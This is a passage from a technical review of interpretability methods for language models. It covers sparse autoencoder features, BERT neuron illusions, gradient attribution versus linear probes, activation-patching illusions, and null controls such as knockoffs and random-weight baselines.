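The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but steering two of the features cut the GPQA score by about half or more. Two of the steered scores are below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Strong steering with an unrelated feature can do similar damage, as the philosophy feature did in Phi-3 Mini. The experiment did not include a random direction, a lower strength or ablation, so it provides little evidence about whether the model uses these features to reason.

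Even if steering had raised benchmark scores, that would not have shown that the features control reasoning. Turning up a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model then continues from its own words, perhaps by checking its work. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier studies had raised scores on such benchmarks with simple changes to the wording. A fair test of a backtracking feature would therefore compare steering it with inserting "wait" into the model's answer. If the two work equally well, the feature may only make the model write the word.

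### One neuron, several meanings

Before anyone used SAEs on chat models, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found a similar problem with neurons in BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that gave it the highest values.

On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to represent the meaning of songs. The questions that activated it most were about "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. On sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to represent historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. On novels, the sentences that activated it most described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

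This was typical of the neurons studied, which showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was top-activating or randomly drawn. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. A convincing set of top sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special, because most random directions have one too.

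Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster changes with the dataset. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. But some directions keep the same meaning across datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words they checked, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more frequent or rarer as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets.

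Held-out data guards against this illusion only if it comes from a different source than the original data. Neuron 221 would probably still have seemed to represent songs if tested on more Quora questions, but a page of Wikipedia would have shown that it doesn't. Which reasoning features a search finds also depends on the data. When Ma and colleagues searched the same Gemma 3 layer with mathematics and then with general questions, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same. We would expect much more overlap if the search were finding features for reasoning in general.

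Testing a label on a new dataset doesn't help if the cue and the property occur together there too. Many collections of written-out reasoning contain "First, I need to", so a feature that responds only to that phrase could pass as a "reasoning" feature on all of them. Hard negatives deliberately include the cue without the property. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank selected examples as the weakest evidence for a label, correct predictions on unseen passages as stronger, and success against hard negatives and counterexamples as the strongest. They add that the test has to suit the label. A feature labelled "backtracking" should still respond when the wording changes, but one labelled "the word 'wait'" need not.

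### Looking at more than one token

One objection is that the search method was poorly suited to finding reasoning features. An ordinary SAE encodes one token at a time, while backtracking takes at least a sentence or two. Scoring a passage by its most active token and cutting it to 64 tokens also favours features for short phrases. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) addresses this by training an SAE on whole reasoning steps.

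To test this idea, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens of text in Qwen3.5-9B-Base and chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking and planning. After fixing the features and their detection thresholds, they had a language model rewrite 100 unseen passages of each kind in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the words that signal it, and the other did the reverse.

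The best backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cues, compared with under 5% for features from two token-level SAEs. This is good evidence that a single feature can detect backtracking across different wordings, though it missed a third of the cases. The comparison favors the new features, because the rewriting targeted the words that had triggered the token-level features and not whatever triggers the new ones. A fairer comparison would also search for counterexamples to the new features.

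The overall results are weaker than the result for backtracking. Wang and colleagues score each SAE by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detects and the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignores. A detector that never activates would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of an SAE trained partly to predict the neighbouring passage scored between 59% and 64%. The paper's steering test averages results over 1,000 features, so it doesn't show whether turning up the backtracking feature makes a model backtrack.

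### Reasoning without a single feature

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. Their strict definition would reject a feature that responds both to a cue and to some part of the reasoning. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, as refusal seems to be in some models, or take a form that no single direction captures. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) also uses the contrast method and describes a feature that is active on words such as "think", "formula" and "must", but it does not claim that the feature causes reasoning.

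There is some causal evidence that features found in reasoning text affect the model's output. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing any of three highly active features severely impaired the model's formal output, and concludes that the same features carry both the reasoning and its format. In one case, though, the variety of the model's vocabulary fell by 63% and the text became repetitive, so the impairment may reflect general damage. Even if it does not, a feature that carries both would fail the claim's third statement, because steering it could not change the reasoning without also changing the format.

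## Factual recall: when the most correlated feature has little effect

A feature can be closely related to the right answer and still have little effect when edited. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen ranked features of Gemma 2 9B by how closely their activity was related to the model's confidence in the right answer across many prompts. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large, so on this prompt that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer.

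The ranking comes from FDFI, which estimates each feature's importance while allowing for correlations between features. Like a plain correlation, it uses only what researchers can observe without editing the model.

Guo and colleagues say they chose this example after seeing their main results. They considered only tasks where another method of choosing features had outperformed FDFI, and only one task on one model qualified. Their rule also selected two other prompts, where the contrast is much weaker. Ablating the 23rd feature raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy, while ablating the top-ranked feature had almost no effect on either.

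### Two predictions for the same edit

Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) the edit that somebody adds to H. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which F changes as each coordinate of H increases. For a small edit, F therefore changes by about Δ(H)·∇F(H). The average of this over prompts is the edit's first-order effect, which Guo and colleagues call the intervention attribution:

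α = average of Δ(H)·∇F(H)

One backward pass per prompt is enough to cover every feature in the dictionary, as with the estimate OpenAI used to rank persona features.

The other way to predict the effect uses observation alone. This method fits a straight line, called a linear probe, to F against the activation's component along the feature's decoder direction, with one point per prompt. The probe's prediction, ρ, is the line's slope times the average change the edit makes in that component. A correlation is the same slope in different units, so the probe can stand in for many methods that choose features by how their activity varies with behaviour.

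Researchers have long known that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work on "amnesic probing", which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In that work, the probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much the task depended on the information.

A probe can fail even when its line fits perfectly. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y. On one prompt it is (1, 0) and F is 1, and on another it is (3, 0) and F is 3. If a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation's component along it is 0.6 on the first prompt and 1.8 on the second. The slope of the probe's line is therefore 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Adding the direction once raises the component by 1, so the probe predicts that F will rise by about 1.67. The table shows three models consistent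 with these observations.

| F(x, y) | F on the two prompts | Probe's prediction | Actual effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 and 3 | 1.67 | 0.6 |
| x + 5y | 1 and 3 | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| x − 5y | 1 and 3 | 1.67 | −3.4 |

The activations vary only along the x axis, so they contain no information about what happens when y changes, and adding more prompts with y = 0 would not provide it. The gradient provides this information because it measures how the model responds to a change in either coordinate, even one that never varies in the data.

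Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If any part of the average edit lies outside the directions in which the observed activations differ, the observations are compatible with every value of α, positive or negative. The proof allows the model's response to include any extra linear function, and we might have reason to rule some of these out. The data alone therefore do not determine the effect, but a correlation could still give the right answer.

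In their experiments, they compared prompts only within groups that had the same answer and length, because a probe fitted to a whole task would mostly pick up differences between answers and lengths. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the activations within a group could differ in at most ten directions, out of thousands. Typically, over 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions, though larger groups would cover more directions.

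### Where the gap comes from

The difference between the two predictions, ρ − α, is exactly the sum of three terms, one of which is due to curvature. For example, suppose F = x³ and the two prompts have x = −1 and x = 1. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the slope of F at each point is 3.

Another term comes from omitted variables. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, but editing the first alone doesn't change the output. Correlated features can cause this, and so can other token positions. The main probe in the study reads only the last token of the prompt. If a feature is active on "Turkey" but not on the last token, "speak", the probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no effect for about a third of the selected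 features even though the gradient predicted a noticeable one.

The third term appears when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. Ablation changes the feature most where it is most active, and the output may be unusually sensitive to the feature on those same prompts. Suppose x is 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and F = x²/4. Setting x to zero changes x only on the second prompt, where the edit is −2 and the slope of F is 1, so α is the average of 0 and −2, or −1. The probe's slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the probe predicts −0.5.

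In this last example, the probe's prediction happens to be right. Ablation lowers F from 1 to 0 on the second prompt and does not change it on the first, so the average change is −0.5. The gradient overestimates the change because the slope flattens as x approaches zero. Attribution is exact only for very small edits, so neither prediction can be trusted without trying the edit.

### Testing both predictions on real edits

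Guo and colleagues tested four pairs of models and SAEs, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven tasks included facts about countries and people, antonyms, arithmetic and the indirect-object task. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others.

They first made small edits to the ten features per task with the largest probe slopes. The gradient-based attribution was closer than the probe to the measured effect for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the typical probe slope was 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution's near-perfect accuracy is unsurprising, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny edit, and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The size of the probe's error is more informative. Random error in the slopes doesn't explain it, since in 20,000 simulations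 where such error was the only cause of disagreement, the typical gap was always smaller than the observed one.

Ablating single features is a harder test of the predictions because the edits are larger. The table shows how often each prediction had the same sign as the effect, and its average error in standard deviations of the log-probability.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Error, gradient | Error, probe |
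|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe gets the sign right less often than a coin toss would because it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive on the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. Its low scores are therefore partly due to reading the feature only at that token. A probe that averages over the whole prompt, as FDFI does, almost never predicts zero for this reason. Guo and colleagues tried two such probes and compared their predictions with the attribution, though not with the actual ablations. The predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the probe, and were typically between 3 and 18 times too large.

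The gradient predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. Within a task, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only at about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

For a developer, it matters more whether attribution picks better features. Guo and colleagues used some of the evaluation prompts to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated those features together on the rest. Sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was not statistically clear, and on Gemma 2 2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. An observational ranking can therefore still be a good way to find candidates. The comparison also counts changes in either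 direction, so a set may rank higher because removing it makes the right answer more likely.

### The patching illusion

The opposite problem is an edit that changes the answer through a route the unedited model does not use. This happened in the constructed example with inputs A and B, where copying one direction made B behave like A although the coordinate that normally carries the signal never changed. Such a direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between prompts but does not affect the output, with a dormant part, which could change the output but hardly varies. When the value along this direction is copied from one prompt into another, a form of activation patching, the difference in the disconnected part also shifts the dormant part, and that shift changes the output.

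In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. They used the indirect-object task, where the model has to choose between two names, and looked at the neurons in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the residual stream. They trained a direction so that copying the activations' component along it from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order would make the model prefer the wrong name. They also trained a direction in the residual stream just after this layer.

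The table shows how much each copy reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone on average, and a larger reduction means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they copied | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 14% | 128% |

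In the neurons, the trained direction had a substantial effect, but copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Dropping the disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself, removed most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so its existence does not depend on anything the layer has learned. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they counted as connected the part read by three attention heads known to copy the name.)

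Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall with GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Copying one direction from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" could change the answer from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and copying all the neurons in the layer did almost nothing. ROME is a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one layer's weights. Earlier researchers had noticed that it works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, and the same pattern may explain why. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an edit along a single direction that depends on a disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

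### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion would also reject directions that are plainly genuine. In their example, a network's three units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. Copying that unit's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but copying only the connected part of its direction gives 1.8.

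The result of 1.8 depends on using the connected part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the original experiments did, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test, but so does the illusory direction. With only one output, every direction has the same connected part up to scale, so this toy network can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Copying the trained direction in the neurons made GPT-2 Small predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components can contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the prediction alone. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the factual recall experiment was trained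 and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce the other prompt's answer. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes such a direction to be the model's representation of a fact, but it also supports the main warning, because the edit succeeded without finding such a representation.

The warning about illusory directions applies less strongly to SAE features than to trained directions. Most feature steering takes place in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because the risk is lower there, and an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the output. Selecting features by output score adds a little pressure towards changing the output, but only among directions already in the dictionary. Attribution would not expose an illusory direction, because the gradient correctly predicts the effect of pushing a dormant part. Guo and colleagues therefore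 treat which mechanism produces a behaviour as a separate question.

### What gradients leave open

Gradients are least reliable for large edits like the one in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which used ten times the feature's maximum activation. Guo and colleagues steered FDFI-selected features by adding up to five times each feature's maximum. When they added the maximum once, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the features, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%. Attribution also became worse at picking the feature with the strongest response per unit of steering. It succeeded in all 28 combinations of model and task at one standard deviation, in 16 at the maximum, and in 5 at five times the maximum, where random choice would succeed in about 3.

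The sum of the predictions for several features may also differ from the effect of ablating them together. On the prompt about Italy, the gradients predicted that ablating FDFI's top ten features together would raise the answer's log-probability by 0.18 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.14. Two of those features were also ablated alone, and the predictions for them were nearly right.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in such estimates to the nonlinear response of the later layers. They add a correction for curvature:

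change in F ≈ Δ·∇F + ½ Δ·CΔ

Here C is the matrix of second derivatives of F. For F = x²/4 at x = 2, an edit of −2 has a first-order estimate of −2 and a correction of +1, which add up to the exact change of −1. The size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate is a reliability score, here 0.5. A score near 0 suggests the first-order estimate is safe to use, while a score near 1 means its error may be as large as the estimate itself. Computing the correction takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass. For larger edits, Zhang and Wang divide the path into steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They don't address the extra curvature that an SAE's encoder can introduce, which they leave to future work.

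Testing specificity takes more than one gradient, because F measures a single output. A feature with a large effect on "Turkish" might have just as large an effect on the grammar of the sentence or the model's willingness to answer. In principle, the same calculation could estimate each feature's effect on each property. If F_k is the score for property k and Δ_j is the edit to feature j, the estimate is the average of Δ_j·∇F_k. The number of backward passes depends on the number of properties and prompts, not on the number of features, so screening a large dictionary would take little compute. But the method would work only for small edits and for properties whose score has a gradient, such as the probability of a fixed answer, which excludes a judge's rating of a finished essay.

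Attribution also doesn't show what a feature means. Ablating the 23rd feature made "Turkish", "Arabic" and "Italian" more likely, so the feature probably doesn't represent a single language. It might promote a different way of continuing the sentence, such as "a variety of languages", or have some broader role. To find out, a researcher would have to check which words become less likely when the feature is removed, then test the resulting label on new prompts.

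## Null controls: how many selected features survive a causal test

Even if the activations of an SAE's 16,384 features were pure noise, some features would appear to be related to any property a researcher tested, such as how formal a prompt is. Across 100 prompts, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 1/√100 = 0.1 in size, and it reaches 0.4 in either direction only about once in 25,000 tries. Among 16,384 features, though, the largest correlation will be about 0.4 in size, and about 40 features will exceed 0.3. On 100 fresh prompts, the top feature's correlation will typically fall back to about 0.1 in size, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

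### Why the winner looks better than it is

A measured correlation is the true correlation plus an error. Selecting the feature with the highest measured correlation favours features with large positive errors, so even a real feature's measured correlation tends to exceed its true one when it is selected. Suppose the dictionary also contains one feature with a true correlation of 0.25. Its measured correlation will reach 0.4 only about 5% of the time, so a noise feature will usually measure higher. When the real feature is selected, its measured correlation will usually be well above 0.25.

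When a researcher labels a feature after selecting it, readers can't easily tell that it was picked from many. The researcher reads the passages on which the feature is most active and writes a description that fits them. This is usually easy. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even most random directions in BERT have top sentences with a visible pattern. Readers who see a feature labelled "formality" with a correlation of 0.4 may think a correlation that high had a one-in-25,000 probability of arising by chance, but that figure applies only to a feature named in advance.

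Besides testing on fresh prompts, a researcher can repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of prompts, and found a difference of 31.55. When the prompts were randomly reassigned to groups, the largest difference in the dictionary averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles and never reached 31.55. Because each shuffle repeats the search over all features, the comparison accounts for the number of features searched. This rules out chance, but the feature may still be responding to something else that differs between the groups, such as a few characteristic words.

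A researcher can also raise the threshold. It would have to be about 0.45 to keep the chance that even one of 16,384 noise features passes below 5%, but the real feature with a correlation of 0.25 would then almost never pass.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

A less strict approach is to accept some false finds but limit their share of the total, called the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. The procedure has four steps:

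1. Generate a copy of every feature without looking at the labels. The copies have the same averages and correlations among themselves as the originals, and each copy is related to the other features in the same way as its original.
2. Train one classifier to predict the property from the originals and the copies together. This gives a coefficient β_j for each original and β̃_j for its copy.
3. Compute W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, which is positive if the original was more useful than the copy.
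4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

The last step works because a useless feature is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of features that score at least t below their copies therefore estimates how many useless features score at least t above theirs.

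Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and to the 512 most active features at one layer of Pythia-70M. With a target rate of 10%, 129 features survived at a threshold of 0.158. The formula allows this only if at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

The paper concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the method limits false finds but doesn't limit how many informative features it misses. For example, if two features carry the same information, the classifier may use only one of them, and the method may miss the other. The 10% limit on false finds is also an average over repeated uses of the method, so the share among these 129 features could be higher.

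The guarantee also requires copies that match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%. As further evidence, the paper reports that W was 5.4 times as large for the selected features as for the rejected ones. But the features were selected based on W, which creates a gap even without a real effect. Taking the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

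Even a perfect version of this test would show only that a feature helps predict sentiment. Enkhbayar did not steer or ablate any of the 129 features.

### From enrichment to intervention

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two layers in each of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It used 60% of its Wikipedia text to train the SAEs, 20% to interpret the features and 20% to test interventions. The three parts contained different articles, so a feature could not pass the intervention test just by matching the vocabulary of an article used to label it.

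The study labeled each feature with the single token most over-represented as the next token when the feature was active. If a token makes up 0.1% of the text but 5% of next tokens when the feature is active, its enrichment is 50. The study took the 150 features whose labels had the highest enrichment from each SAE, 600 in all.

It then subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Let ΔL_C be the increase in loss where the labelled token comes next, and ΔL_other the increase everywhere else. The test statistic is

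S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of that difference

A feature counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. This means that removing the feature worsened the prediction of its own token clearly more than it worsened other predictions on average.

The study also matched each feature with up to three controls from the same SAE, which had a similar activation rate and strength but a different label. It tested each control on the original feature's token. Of the 600 features, 191 had a token that occurred too few times in the last part of the text, and 4 had no suitable control. The intervention supported 45% of the remaining 405 features, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls.

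This result supports using enrichment to find candidates. Removing an equally active feature almost never had the same selective effect, so general damage alone does not explain the 45%. The comparison slightly favours the selected features because it combined the three controls by majority vote, which is harder to pass than a single test. With one control per selected feature, the control rate was 2%, about what chance alone would produce at a cut-off of 1.96.

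But 55% of the features failed, although all of them scored far above the enrichment threshold of 4. Choosing a feature to ablate by enrichment alone would have been wrong more often than right, at least by this test. The study also tried 16 deliberately meaningless features, including random directions and features that were almost never active. None scored above 1.2 on enrichment, so they were all rejected, but so easily that this shows little about the features that passed.

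Some features may have failed because the test was not sensitive enough. To check this, the study also ablated directions that should matter, given by the gradient of the labelled token's score.

| Model and layer | Selected features supported | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
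| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions and supported 40% of the selected features, so low sensitivity probably doesn't explain most of the failures there. In the larger model, removing the gradient direction at layer 8 usually hurt the labelled token less than other tokens, so we can't use gradient directions to measure the test's sensitivity there.

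The result also depends on the intervention. Adding each feature where it was normally inactive helped the labelled token for 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. In total, 70% of the features had support from at least one of the two interventions. Adding a feature is the more relevant test for steering, but it was not the test planned in advance, and the study ran it without matched controls, so nobody knows how many unrelated features would have passed.

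Counting the 191 excluded features as failures would reduce the success rate from 45% to 31%. Of these features, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend". That token occurred 140 times in the text used for labelling, all in one article, and never in the text used for testing. The excluded features had nearly the same median enrichment as the others (52.6 against 55.4), so the score was no help in spotting labels that might rest on a single article.

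Several parts of the method were changed after the first results came in, including how a label was defined and how a feature was removed. The paper discloses this, and the first run gave a similar success rate of 46%, against 7% for controls. So the main contrast doesn't depend on the changes, although the very low control rate in the final results partly does.

A supported feature may still have wide side effects. The test compares one token with the average of all the others, so a feature could pass even if removing it badly damaged the prediction of fifty other tokens, as long as thousands were unaffected.

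### What random directions can do

Random directions often pass a steering test that counts any consistent effect as success. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features that change which persona a model adopts, steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers. At those layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the directions passed the study's threshold for an effect.

The kind of effect was more informative. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random directions had no distinct effect across different groups of tests, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. Some real features brought out the model's normal assistant persona, but none of the random directions did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random directions had not gone through the same selection as the features, but it shows that a control should be judged by whether it changes the property named in the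 feature's label.

A random direction drawn evenly from the whole space is also a rather weak control, because most of that space may matter little to the model. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds two other controls. The first draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. The second takes pairs of examples with and without a property, randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, and averages the results. It uses the same data and calculation as difference-in-means but is meant to remove the connection to the property. This can fail when there are few pairs. With four pairs, there is a one-in-eight chance that either all or none of the differences are flipped, which reproduces the original direction or its exact opposite.

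### SAEs with random parts

If a dictionary of random directions scores as well as a trained one, the score can't be evidence that training found meaningful features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three kinds of SAE to test this. One had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

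They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures:

- **Reconstruction** is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.
- **Interpretability** is how accurately a language model can use a feature's label to tell which passages activate it.
- **Probing** is how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept, such as sentiment or a profession.
- **Causal editing** is how well changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

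The summary reports that the random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline figures come from whichever baseline did best on each measure. The paper's appendix gives more detail, with three training runs of each SAE and 30 comparisons across two SAE designs and three layers in two models. The table counts how often the trained SAE was significantly better.

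| Measure | Against frozen decoders and encoders | Against soft-frozen decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| Probing | 19 of 24 | 2 of 6 |
| Causal editing | 20 of 24 | 0 of 6 |

Reconstruction therefore always separated trained SAEs from random ones. Probing and causal editing usually did so when part of the SAE was completely random, but mostly did not when it was soft-frozen. Korznikov and colleagues evaluated interpretability only once, so there is no such test for it. In that run, the soft-frozen SAE nearly matched the trained one, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

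The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a target orthogonal to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can have a cosine to a feature about thirty times as large as a random direction would. That may be enough to edit a fact, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of lining up closely with any particular feature.

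Their own results fit this reading. The editing score averages success on the targeted fact with stability of the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. For one of the two SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68 as they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95. With completely frozen directions, it was about 0.56. Most of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing therefore disappears when its directions are frozen at random. At the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so they matched the baselines mainly because neither did much better than an edit that does nothing.

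The editing test also learns which features to change and can change many at once, so it provides little evidence about single features. Probing comes closer to testing the claim about labels, but it picks the best of 73,728 features. A random direction in a model's activations correlates slightly with many concepts. These correlations are real, so they would persist in fresh data, unlike those found in pure noise. A researcher therefore needs to test whether the best trained feature beats the best random one after an equally large search.

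Noise in the measures also makes a difference harder to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the collection of tests that supplied the probing and editing measures. Two other tests performed so badly that Chanin recommends dropping them, and the rest varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed. Failing to find a difference with three training runs per SAE therefore doesn't prove that the two are equal.

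### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. These models had learned nothing, so their SAEs could not contain features for learned computations.

The main measure was a task called fuzzing. A language model is given a feature's label and some passages with highlighted tokens, and predicts whether the highlights mark where the feature is active. In many settings, and especially in larger models, the labels scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too. The difference between random and trained models was clearer in small models such as Pythia-70M.

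This is probably because a random model still receives real text. The word "the" enters the model as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers transform that list without erasing it. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "the", and its label will be correct. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of every token its own random numbers, the fuzzing score dropped to near chance.

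Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones: the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or two tokens. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models. A dictionary full of features for individual words can therefore still get a good average label score.

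Some readers online took this result as a refutation of SAEs. According to a reply to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, considered the result valid but partly explained by the particular system that wrote and scored the labels. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, and that their criticism concerns the average scores.

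Not all methods fail this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features directly in the coordinates of three models' activations, without an SAE. In versions of the models with random weights, it found none of the 175 features in two models and 11 in the third. The average detection score was 0.16 to 0.19 lower than in the trained models.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that random SAEs and random models test different explanations for a score. A random SAE shows how much of the score comes from the trained dictionary, while a random model shows how much comes from the text and the model's architecture. Neither tests whether a particular feature does what its label suggests.

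### An audit with known features

In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model whose true features are known. It compresses 32 input features into eight dimensions, and it learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained one good SAE and one deliberately poor one on the compressed activations, matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, and tested the matches by intervention.

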